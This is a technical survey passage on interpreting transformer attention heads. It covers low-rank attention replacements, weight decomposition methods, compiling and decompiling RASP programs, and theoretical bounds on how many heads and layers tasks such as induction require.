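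Each unit's output divides exactly among the tokens it attends to, which makes the unit easy to inspect. To measure how readable the units are, the team had GPT-4o describe each one from its strongest examples and then predict its activity on other text. In 24 comparisons with attention-output SAEs across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. So a Lorsa unit is roughly as readable as an SAE feature, and it also has a fixed attention pattern.

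Lorsa recovered several known kinds of head, including induction and mover heads. It also found a family of arithmetic units in Llama-3.1-8B. For "36 + 62 =", six units fetch the two numbers, each with a loose test:

| Number | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | from 27 to 43 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | from 55 to 99 | from 38 to 63 | ends in 2 |

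Only 36 passes all three tests in the first row, and only 62 passes all three in the second, so the units together identify each number even though none does so alone. This explains how attention moves the numbers to the equals sign before the model adds them.

To find how many original heads contribute to each unit in Pythia-160M, the team also counted the fewest heads that together account for more than 90% of the unit's output. About half the units came from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and the rest from more. (The paper's main text gives 25% as the share spread over several heads, which doesn't match its detailed analysis.) As with the multi-token transcoder, duplication explains some of this spread. For example, one unit that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two ordinary induction heads.

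Lorsa's error is generally larger than an SAE's on the same layer, partly because Lorsa has to predict the layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE receives the output it reconstructs. The two methods' errors are correlated, so both may be missing the same things. Most of the trained Lorsa units never become active. The team could trace induction from one layer to the next in a two-layer model whose attention and MLPs they had replaced entirely, but their early attempts to find Q- or K-composition between Lorsa units in larger models failed.

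### Splitting the weights themselves

A replacement layer can match the original's output while computing it in a different way, and one cannot edit the original model by editing its replacement. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the trained weight matrices into pieces that add up to them:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads along the direction v_c and writes along u_c, and Δ is the remainder. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but its pieces must be orthogonal, and their number is limited to the rank of the matrix. This method allows more pieces than dimensions, so it can separate features stored in superposition.

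In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a version called VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, which they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at any one position.

A second network learns to predict how important each piece is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then tests these predictions by weakening pieces. A piece with importance g may keep any fraction of its strength from g to 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays whole and a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The objective has five terms:

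- the change in the model's predictions when a search picks the most harmful permitted weakening
- the change when the weakening is random
- the number of pieces in use
- an extra charge for pieces that are in use often
- the size of Δ

Requiring the output to survive any permitted weakening of the unimportant pieces is stricter than requiring it to survive their removal all at once. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would discard them, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. The stricter requirement also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because weakened copies that remain partly on would make the output too large. The number of pieces VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold, whereas transcoders trained for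 comparison kept using nearly all the units they were given.

The decomposition reproduces the model only roughly. The original model has a loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 for all the pieces together without Δ. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance at each position raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after 11.8% of its training. The protection against harmful weakening is also limited. When the search for harmful weakening ran for 20 steps, the divergence between the original and the weakened model's predictions was 0.83, and with 160 steps it was 25. A gap this large means that the predicted importances hold only against random or mildly hostile changes, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

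### One previous-token behaviour across several heads

The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one tall matrix, and so do the key matrices, so a single piece can serve every head. A head's attention score then splits into pairs of a query piece c and a key piece k:

score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · x_i) s^h_ck(i − j) (v_k · x_j)

The pieces read the same directions in every head. Only the middle factor differs between heads. It depends on the distance between the positions because the model uses rotary encoding.

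In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token and would normally be called a "previous-token head", but other heads in the layer attend there too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to one query piece and one key piece. The query piece is important at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%, so the pair hardly responds to the content of the text. It acts as a nearly constant preference for nearby positions, strongest in the previous-token head but present in others.

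Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Deleting any other query piece had no visible effect on average attention. These results alone don't prove that the pair is responsible, because the same query piece also works with a different key piece to attend to punctuation and line breaks. But removing only the pair's contribution to the scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown it.

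The heads share a rule for which positions to attend to, but they seem to move different information from those positions. The subspaces their OV circuits read overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly less, although Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. They do not call this arrangement superposition because they reserve that word for layers that perform more computations than they have heads.

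The finding that most pieces span several heads calls for caution because the objective penalizes each piece in use. One piece that serves six heads therefore incurs a smaller penalty than six pieces that serve one each, even if the heads use the same input for unrelated purposes. The deletions show that the shared piece matters in several heads, but whether the heads form one mechanism depends on what later layers do with their outputs, which the team did not study.

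Some behaviours are less spread out across heads. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is". Its effect is strong in one head, weaker in a second and negligible in the rest. It also produces false matches, sometimes attending from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### The indirect object circuit, piece by piece

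A four-layer model is very small, and VPD may not work as well on larger ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes a method, ASPD, that ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the residual stream. A piece is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. ASPD trains the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, and the same features to reproduce the residual stream. The training signal therefore doesn't have to travel back from the model's final predictions through all the later layers.

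The comparison of the methods used one matrix from each of three models. A judge model received four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3 8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

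VPD scored near chance on the two larger models. In their own tests, Bushnaq and colleagues ignored positions where a piece has an importance of 0.1 or less. Doing the same here raised VPD's score on GPT-2 small to 0.53 but barely helped on the other models. The inventors of a competing method ran these tests, but the results are the best evidence so far that VPD does not simply scale up. A transcoder whose units are treated as pieces of the weights did as well as ASPD on the only attention matrix in the comparison.

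Cao and colleagues also deleted pieces to change a chosen output feature. On the Qwen matrix, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random pieces, but only about 5% of the total change fell on it. ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, because adding that requirement gave mixed or worse results in their tests. The pieces reproduce what the matrix does on typical text, but this doesn't show that the matrix is made of them.

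The team then split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked again at the circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had established which heads affect which. ASPD puts a description on the links:

| Head | What the pieces respond to | Where the signal goes |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | repeated names and tokens | values and keys of inhibition head 8.6 |
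| Induction head 5.5 | names (query) and tokens that follow names (key) | values and keys of inhibition head 8.6 |
| Inhibition head 8.6 | names and pronouns, more strongly when repeated (values) | queries of the movers and negative movers |

Deleting the matching query and key pieces from the induction head's weights suppressed its induction pattern. Deleting one such pair from the inhibition head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. This intervention acts directly on the weights and is more precise than path patching, which needed a second sentence and replaced a head's whole output.

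Cao and colleagues analyse a single sentence, about Mary and John, and say that they only partly understand several pieces with similar behaviour. They also note that the key piece in the induction head represents "token after a name", when one would expect "token after John". With only one query piece and one key piece, the query piece multiplies the scores of all earlier positions by the same number. As long as that number is positive, the head would prefer the same position whether the current token was "Mary" or "John". The pair can explain why the head looks for tokens that follow names, but other pieces must make it choose the right name.

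### How many directions a unit needs

The same problem affects the output side, because a unit with one output direction always writes a multiple of the same vector. It can promote "fox" strongly or weakly, but unlike an induction head, it cannot promote "fox" after one word and "dog" after another. Lorsa therefore breaks induction into many units, including ones for last names, abbreviations, "ve" and Italian text. It also has a unit that promotes "Four" and "Five", presumably a fragment of succession. Each fragment is easy to label, but even together the labels do not describe the rule "copy whatever came next", which also covers words that no unit was found for.

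Matching seems to need several directions as well. He et al. reduced the dimension of Lorsa's QK circuits while keeping the number of parameters constant, and the error rose sharply once the dimension fell below that of the original heads. They suggest that some units may need high-dimensional QK circuits, since an induction head has to match many different previous tokens. Lorsa's units therefore have a simple output but a complicated condition for producing it, and He et al. worry that units sharing a QK circuit may not be fully understandable individually.

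Jermyn and colleagues grouped the multi-token transcoder's features by their head-loading vectors to see whether attentional features come in two sizes, with one direction for skip-trigrams and many for copying. Features in one group use nearly the same mixture of heads but differ in what they move, so a large group could be a single behaviour with many output directions. Two sizes of behaviour should have produced many small groups and a few large ones.

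The group sizes followed a smooth power law, in which larger groups become steadily rarer with no gap between small and large. The result held when the team varied the number of groups over many orders of magnitude. It also held for an SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together, so studying only one layer does not explain the lack of a gap. The team concluded that attention behaviours probably form a continuum, from narrow ones that move a single fact to broad ones that move much of the residual stream.

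However, group size measures rank only indirectly. Two unrelated behaviours that use the same polysemantic head would fall into one group, and a larger dictionary might split one behaviour into more features. The power law is good evidence against giving every unit the same size, but weaker evidence about the true sizes.

Bushnaq and colleagues also noticed that some of their pieces, though each reads only a single direction, took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along that direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. They address the question of rank by finding small pieces first and then joining those that belong together, though they seldom needed the joined versions in their analyses. Jermyn and colleagues suggest training units with a range of sizes from the start.

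### Models built to be readable

Researchers can also build the constraint into the original training, so that no replacement is needed. Cao and colleagues cite two examples of models whose weight structure is readable by design. Models with bilinear MLPs multiply two linear functions of the input together, which allows their weights to be analyzed algebraically. In weight-sparse transformers, most weights are zero and each part connects to few others.

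Such a model has no reconstruction error, because the readable parts are the model. But the constraint can lower performance. Forcing weights to zero only removes options, so the best constrained model of a given size can at most match the best unconstrained one on its training data. A readable circuit in a constrained model may also differ from the one an ordinary model learns for the same task, just as Adhikari's tiny transformers solved indirect object identification without anything like GPT-2's 26 heads.

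## Heads as instructions in a program

The circuit for indirect objects describes what 26 heads do on one kind of sentence. A program would be more general, because the same few instructions apply to texts of any length. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language in which each instruction corresponds to something a transformer can do. RASP represents an attention head as a pair of instructions, "select" and "aggregate".

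### Counting letters with one head

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens of the text and their positions. "Select" compares a value at each reading position with a value at every position and builds a table with a yes or no for each pair, which corresponds to the attention pattern. "Aggregate" takes a sequence of values and averages the selected ones for each reading position. A third kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. RASP describes transformers without a mask, so a position can also select later positions.

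Suppose the program has to count how often each letter of "hello" occurs. It can select all positions with the same letter, but averaging over them won't give the count, because an average doesn't show how many numbers went into it. Weiss and colleagues therefore put a start marker before the text and have every position select it too. The program then averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If a letter occurs c times, the selection covers 1 + c positions, so the average is 1/(1 + c). An MLP recovers c by computing 1/average − 1.

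| Reading from | Selected positions | Average | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | start, h | 1/2 | 1 |
| e | start, e | 1/2 | 1 |
| either l | start, both l's | 1/3 | 2 |
| o | start, o | 1/2 | 1 |

The average here is the attention weight on the start marker. A head that attends to such a marker may be doing nothing, but it could also be counting, as the program shows.

Without a start marker, the count takes two heads. A RASP program for a task gives a number of layers and heads that should be enough for it, and Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to check this. Their program for reversing a text needs two layers, because the model first has to work out the text's length. Two-layer models averaged 99.9% accuracy on this task, and one-layer models 23.1%. The program for sorting also needs two layers, yet one-layer models reached 99.0%. They had learned a different algorithm from the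 one in the program. The texts contained only 100 different tokens, so the models could apparently count each token and work out the sorted list from the counts.

### Exact selection and softmax averaging

RASP's yes-or-no table is an idealisation, since a softmax gives some weight to every position that the mask doesn't hide. For the letter count to work, all selected positions need the same score and the others need a much lower one. If the gap is 5, each unselected position counts as e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 of a selected one. For an "l" in "hello", the three other letters raise the count from 2 to 2.02, which an MLP can round. If the text contained 1,000 other letters, the count would be 8.7. A model can therefore approximate a correct program on short texts and still fail on long ones.

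Unlike a yes-or-no table, the softmax can also weight positions unequally and favour the best match without a fixed standard for what counts as a match. Weiss and colleagues note that their most efficient program for checking two kinds of nested brackets would require an extra instruction that keeps only the highest-scoring position.

### Compiling programs into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. It works in six steps:

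1. List the program's operations and which ones depend on which.
2. Work out every value that each operation can produce.
3. Build attention heads for the select–aggregate pairs and MLPs for the operations on single positions.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve a separate set of directions in the residual stream for each variable.
6. Convert the result into weight matrices.

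For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x" and a head averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction.

Researchers know exactly how a compiled model works, so they can use it to test whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for this purpose, one of 121 programs and one of 86. But compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, with no layer normalisation and separate directions for each variable, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model.

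Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover programs from compiled weights. More than 30% of the recovered programs matched the originals exactly, and more than 70% computed the same function. The network learned from many pairs of programs and weights, which do not exist for ordinary models. To make their compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unneeded variables and stored less important ones in superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* goes further by translating compiled models into ones whose weights are distributed like those from ordinary training.

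### Training models that print as code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers under constraints that allow a direct translation into Python, instead of compiling a program that a person has written. The residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables. Each head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and a table pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. The head copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from the start of the text if nothing matches. MLPs become lookup tables, and a second type of head can count matches.

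Gradient descent can't directly train a model that makes only all-or-nothing choices, so Friedman and colleagues started each choice as a mixture of options and sharpened the mixture until one option remained. On a small task that required induction, the induction mechanism is easy to recognise in the printed code, which contains lines such as "if the token is 'a', attend where the previous token was 'a'".

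Friedman and colleagues reported that these models performed on par with standard transformers of similar size, on tasks that included sorting, recognising balanced brackets and classifying text. A recent audit by Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, is less favourable. They trained 240 models on each of nine algorithmic tasks and checked whether whole answers were correct, not just individual tokens. The best models scored:

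| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| List values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

A program can score perfectly on sampled tests and still contain a mistake. One counting program returned 6 for an input of seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted correctly but had no label "7" to output, because no training example had required one. Lee and colleagues then tested another counting model on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, all on inputs where a value occurred six or seven times. After they added training examples with large counts, five retrained models answered every input correctly. The readable format helped them find the bug, explain it and confirm the fix.

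The code is much harder to read for more complicated tasks. The programs for listing values by frequency have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct output is 4, 3, 1, but one program produced 4, 4, 1. For the second place, the rest of the program scored 3 slightly higher than 4, at 15.89 to 15.80. A head correctly counted four 4s, but the program used this count to subtract 8.58 from the score for 3 and only 1.45 from the score for 4. Lee and colleagues could explain this error, but not the program's overall method.

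Accuracy also drops when training replaces mixtures with definite choices. At one point, an addition model that still used mixtures got 90.5% of answers right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%. Better training examples and other changes raised the best addition model to 76.3%. Training did not find a correct program for addition or frequency ranking, although the format allows them, since Lee and colleagues had written correct programs for both by hand. Their program for frequency ranking needs a very large lookup table.

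### Predicting which tasks extend to longer texts

The same objection applies to ordinary transformers, because training might not produce a program that someone could write into the weights. Researchers can test whether it does by studying length generalisation, the ability to handle texts longer than those in training. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer texts on tasks that a short RASP-L program solves at every length. RASP-L is a version of RASP restricted to operations that transformers are likely to learn.

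C-RASP, a related language, is based on counting. A program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, then check whether a weighted sum of such counts is above zero. The result is a new yes-or-no condition, which the program can count in turn. To check whether brackets balance, for example, it subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, and also counts the positions where this difference has been negative:

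| Text so far | ( | |) |)( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative positions so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Brackets balance if both numbers are zero at the end. The full text has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because the second number is 1.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that transformers generalise to longer texts on every task with a C-RASP program, even if the program uses certain simple facts about positions. The proof assumes an idealised form of learning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this as a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer texts, that eventually implement the same algorithm. The guarantee covers models with no position encoding or with a learned vector for each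 position, but not models with rotary encoding.

The theorem also doesn't establish how long the training texts have to be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a recent result that no procedure can calculate a sufficient length for every C-RASP program. It describes the PARITY_k family of tasks as a problem for the theory, because transformers fail to generalise on them even for small k. It still calls C-RASP the most predictive framework available.

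Experiments on formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) support that judgement. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 tokens stayed accurate at lengths of up to 500 if the language had a C-RASP program. On other languages, accuracy fell steadily as the strings got longer. This difference held across random initialisations. In these experiments, the existence of a C-RASP program predicted whether a model would generalise to longer strings, but the model could do so by some method other than that program.

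### Recovering programs from ordinary models

Weiss and colleagues provided some early evidence about the methods that models learn. They trained a transformer to count tokens without telling it where to attend, and its head's attention pattern closely matched the one in their program. In a transformer trained to reverse sequences, only the second layer's pattern matched. The first layer favoured the last position, whereas the program attended equally to all positions. They compared attention patterns by eye and did not examine the rest of the computation.

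Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted whole programs from small transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. They first translated each entire model into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that averages with a softmax instead of selecting exactly. As in path expansion, each route through the heads becomes a variable. Every pair of variables that a head could compare gets its own "select" line. The program adds these lines together before applying the softmax, so it includes Q- and K-composition without treating their effects on attention as additive. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation.

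The resulting program is too long to read. For a model with four layers of four heads, it has 16,201,616 lines. The second step removes lines while keeping the predictions nearly the same, and tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations such as "same token" or "one position earlier". The team counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same complete answer as the model on at least 90% of random inputs. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens but tested the programs on inputs of up to 150.

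The 16-million-line program was for finding the most frequent token in a text, and pruning reduced it to three lines: average the tokens, use each token's share as its logit, and apply the final softmax. For "hello", the shares are 0.4 for "l" and 0.2 for each of the other letters, so the answer is "l". A one-layer model trained on the same task gave the same three lines.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Models generalised | Program extracted from these |
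|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method automatically recovered the induction mechanism for copying a text without repeated tokens. The program for brackets nested up to four deep uses a version of the start-marker trick from the letter count. A head averages over all tokens so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker. There is only one marker, so its share is the contribution of a single token. After the marker and "(()", the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference between the first two equals one marker share, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket while the difference is less than four marker shares.

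Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP programs compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs if the D-RASP programs ignore positions, round their results to a fixed precision, and use weights that make every attention weight a ratio of whole numbers. A position with an attention score of log 2, for instance, counts twice. Under these conditions, softmax averaging can therefore do no more than count and compare.

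### How far the extracted programs answer the objection

These extractions are the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce the kinds of programs that theorists write. The programs come from the model's own weights, whereas a program fitted only to the model's answers could use a different method. But pruning finds a program sufficient to reproduce the answers. The model may also compute them in other ways, as the circuit for indirect objects did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that different pruning settings can yield different programs from the same model, though the programs are often similar.

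The method failed on five formal languages even though the models generalised, because layer normalisation did something that a linear operation could not reproduce. One of the five was brackets nested up to three deep. Since the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, this failure probably has more to do with the particular trained model than with the task.

The models that generalise are usually the ones from which a program can be extracted, but there are exceptions. The team trained ten models from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On finding the most frequent token, all ten generalised, and the method extracted the same program from each. On copying texts in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised, but the method extracted programs from only seven, and found four different programs among them. On a task that interleaves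 three majority votes, none of the ten generalised, but the method still extracted programs from two.

The method also failed to extract a program from some models, even for the inputs they handled well. The team tried it on six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When the programs had to match the models only at the training lengths, the method worked on three. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation alone reduced agreement with the original model almost to zero.

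Huang and colleagues have not tried the method on language models, and they doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model. They think language models may contain small programs for particular algorithmic tasks, and they point to induction heads as a reason to look for them. The method would first have to be extended to handle rotary position encoding and models whose layer normalisation has no linear replacement.

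## How many heads a task needs, and how complex a trained head is

A program for a task shows that some transformer can perform it, but not how small that transformer could be. To find the minimum, theorists treat a head as a channel of limited capacity. A head compares positions only through the few dimensions of its queries and keys, and it passes on a single averaged vector at each reading position. Theorists use each of these limits to prove that certain models are too small for certain tasks.

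### The low-rank bottleneck

A head that reads a text of n positions computes an n × n table of scores, and the rank of this table can't exceed the head size, the number of entries in a query. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the head size is at least n and the vectors at the n positions are linearly independent, the head can produce any attention pattern without zeros, given the right weights. If the head size is smaller than n, some patterns are impossible.

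For example, suppose a head of size one has keys 1, 2 and 3 at three positions. A query q gives them the scores q, 2q and 3q. The head attends most to the third position if q is positive and to the first if q is negative, so no query makes it attend most to the second.

This matters because models usually have smaller heads when they have more of them, which keeps the size of the attention layer constant. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the trade-off on BERT-large, which has a stream of 1,024 dimensions and spent most of its training on texts of 128 tokens. With more than eight heads, each head is smaller than the text is long:

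| Heads | Head size | Question answering (F1) | Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.89 | 85.0 |
| 16 | 64 | 90.61 | 84.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 90.45 | 84.4 |

The decline fits the theory but is small. Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended making the head size equal to the text length, regardless of the number of heads. In a stream of 512 dimensions with a head size of 128, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the F1 score from 89.6 to 90.95, but nearly doubled the number of parameters.

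Model builders did not take up this advice. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) reports that most transformers still use a head size of 64 to 128, even though the stream has grown from 512 dimensions in the original design to 8,192 in a LLaMA model. Small heads work partly because they rarely need to produce arbitrary patterns. The paper cites a proof that a rank of about log n is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each position attends to only a few others.

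A head can pick out any single position with only two dimensions, if its numbers are precise enough. If the keys are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a query that points at one key matches that key best. With 1,000 keys, the dot product with each neighbouring key is only 0.00002 lower, so the head has to multiply the dot products by about 250,000 to get a gap of 5 between the scores. A head can therefore make up for low rank with large weights and high precision, which is why the next kind of bound counts precision as well as width.

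### A communication game for induction

Induction heads rely on information from a head in an earlier layer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer model must be very large to perform induction. The proof converts the model into a strategy for a communication game.

In the game, Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then give that bit's value. Because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, her message needs at least k bits. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the wrong value for one of them at any position where they differ.

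Suppose that a one-layer model performs induction without errors. Alice and Bob can then play as follows:

1. They form a text in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol from Bob. Bob's symbol is "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before every other bit. The text ends with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. Induction from the last "?" gives 1, the bit Bob wants.
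2. Both players know that the last token is "?", so both can compute its query in every head. For each head, Alice adds up e^score over her positions and computes the weighted average of the values there.
3. She sends Bob this total and this average for each head.
4. Bob combines them with his own totals and averages, which gives him the exact output of every head. He runs the rest of the model and reads off the answer.

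Step 4 works because the softmax average needs only one partial sum from each player. If Alice's positions have a total of 6 and an average value of 2, and Bob's have a total of 2 and an average value of 10, the head's output is (6 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 8 = 4. Bob doesn't need to know which tokens produced Alice's numbers.

Let the model have h heads of width m and store numbers with p bits of precision. Alice sends m + 1 numbers per head, each with a few times p bits, so her whole message has C · h · m · p bits for some constant C. This must be at least k, and the text has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

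h · m · p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

Heads × width × precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. If we ignore the constants, a model with a width of 128 and 16 bits of precision would need 100,000 / (128 × 16), or about 49 heads, for a text of 100,000 tokens.

The useful result is the rate of growth, not that figure, which depends heavily on the constants in the proof. Alice has only 50,000 bits, and with roughly 64 bits for each number she sends, a head's message has about 8,300 bits, so the proof requires only about six heads. The proof also doesn't show that six or 49 heads would be enough. Its model may use any function to compute queries, keys and values, so a real model, which computes them with matrices, may need far more heads.

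A two-layer model avoids this growth because it needs only a fixed number of heads of fixed width, with precision proportional to log n. Doubling the length of the text doubles the minimum size of a one-layer model, but adds only a fixed number of bits to each number in a two-layer model. In a one-layer model, the contribution of each of Alice's bits to the sum can't depend on the preceding symbol, but in a two-layer model a previous-token head supplies that symbol.

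*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough for basic induction, even without MLPs. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough for induction that matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one, for any k. Earlier constructions used three layers, and earlier work had suggested that shallow models need a number of heads proportional to k. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a one-layer model that recognises balanced brackets must grow in proportion to the length of the text, a limit similar to the one for induction.

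### Longer chains of lookups

Suppose a text lists the employers of n people and the cities of n employers, then asks in which city Anna works. The answer takes two lookups, one for Anna's employer and one for the employer's city. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single layer of H heads with width d and precision p cannot always answer such questions if

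H(d + 1)p < n log n

The proof uses three players. Faye knows the cities, Grace knows the employers, and Xavier knows which person the question is about. In a single layer, Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye doesn't know which employer matters, so she has to send her entire table, even if Grace tells Xavier everything she knows. There are nⁿ possible tables, so this takes n log₂ n bits. The H heads carry H(d + 1)p bits, because each sends d numbers for an average and one for a total, at p bits per number. With 12 heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers, that is 12,480 bits, so the layer can't always answer correctly once the tables have more than about 1,200 entries.

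With more layers, a model can do many lookups quickly. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task that repeats the induction lookup k times. In the text "b d a b c a", the first lookup goes from the last "a" to the earlier "a" and returns the "b" after it. The second lookup goes from that "b" to the earlier "b" and returns the "d" after it.

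For k lookups, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each are enough, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. After two layers, every position stores where its own lookup leads. In the next layer, each position attends to that destination and copies the destination's pointer, so it stores where two lookups lead. Each further layer doubles the number of lookups, so 6 layers are enough for sixteen lookups and 11 for a thousand.

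Sanford and colleagues also argue that much shallower models of modest size can't do this, although this part depends on an unproven conjecture. They show that attention layers and networks of computers with small memories can simulate each other, with about one layer per round of messages. The conjecture is that such a network needs a number of rounds proportional to log n to distinguish one ring of n points from two rings of half the size. In experiments, trained transformers needed about the predicted depth and learned something similar to the doubling method. But the model that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to search trees instead moved up mostly one edge per layer.

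Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first lower bound for models with several layers that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of L lookups in which doubling fails. Each lookup needs the result of the one before and also a separate instruction, and all the instructions come at the end of the text. Because of the mask, earlier positions can't see the instructions, so they can't combine lookups in advance. A model with L + 1 layers can solve the task at a very small size, but a model with L layers cannot solve it if

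H · d · p ≤ n^(1 / 2^(4L))

Without the mask, about log L layers are enough. A one-layer model can also solve the task if it outputs each intermediate result as a token, which proves that chain-of-thought reasoning can help.

The bound matters in theory because it shows that one missing layer can force a model's size to grow as a power of the text length, but it doesn't constrain models of realistic size. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so the bound for a text of a million tokens is about 1.06. The bound would rule out a two-layer model with 12 heads of width 64 and 16-bit numbers only if the text were at least about 10^1047 tokens long.

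### From the bounds to a trained model

A lower bound holds for every setting of the weights, so a one-layer model below the limit for induction must fail on at least one text of that length, however it is trained. But the bound doesn't measure how common the failures are. The induction proof relies on texts in which every second token is an arbitrary bit, and a model that fails on some of those may do well on ordinary prose.

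A model above the limit may also fail, because training may not find weights that work. Conversely, a model may need fewer layers than a correct program for the task has, as with the one-layer models that Weiss and colleagues trained to sort.

Finally, these bounds don't show which head does what. The induction bound depends only on heads × width × precision, so it is the same for ten heads of width 64 as for five of width 128, even though the two are far from equivalent for some tasks.

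### A few large heads or many small ones

Amsel and colleagues studied a task in which each input is a vector of length 1 and the model must return whichever of several vectors is nearest to a given one. A single head can do this if its head size equals the vectors' dimension d. Its QK circuit is a large multiple of the identity matrix, so the score is proportional to the dot product, which is highest for the nearest vector. The OV circuit copies that vector unchanged.

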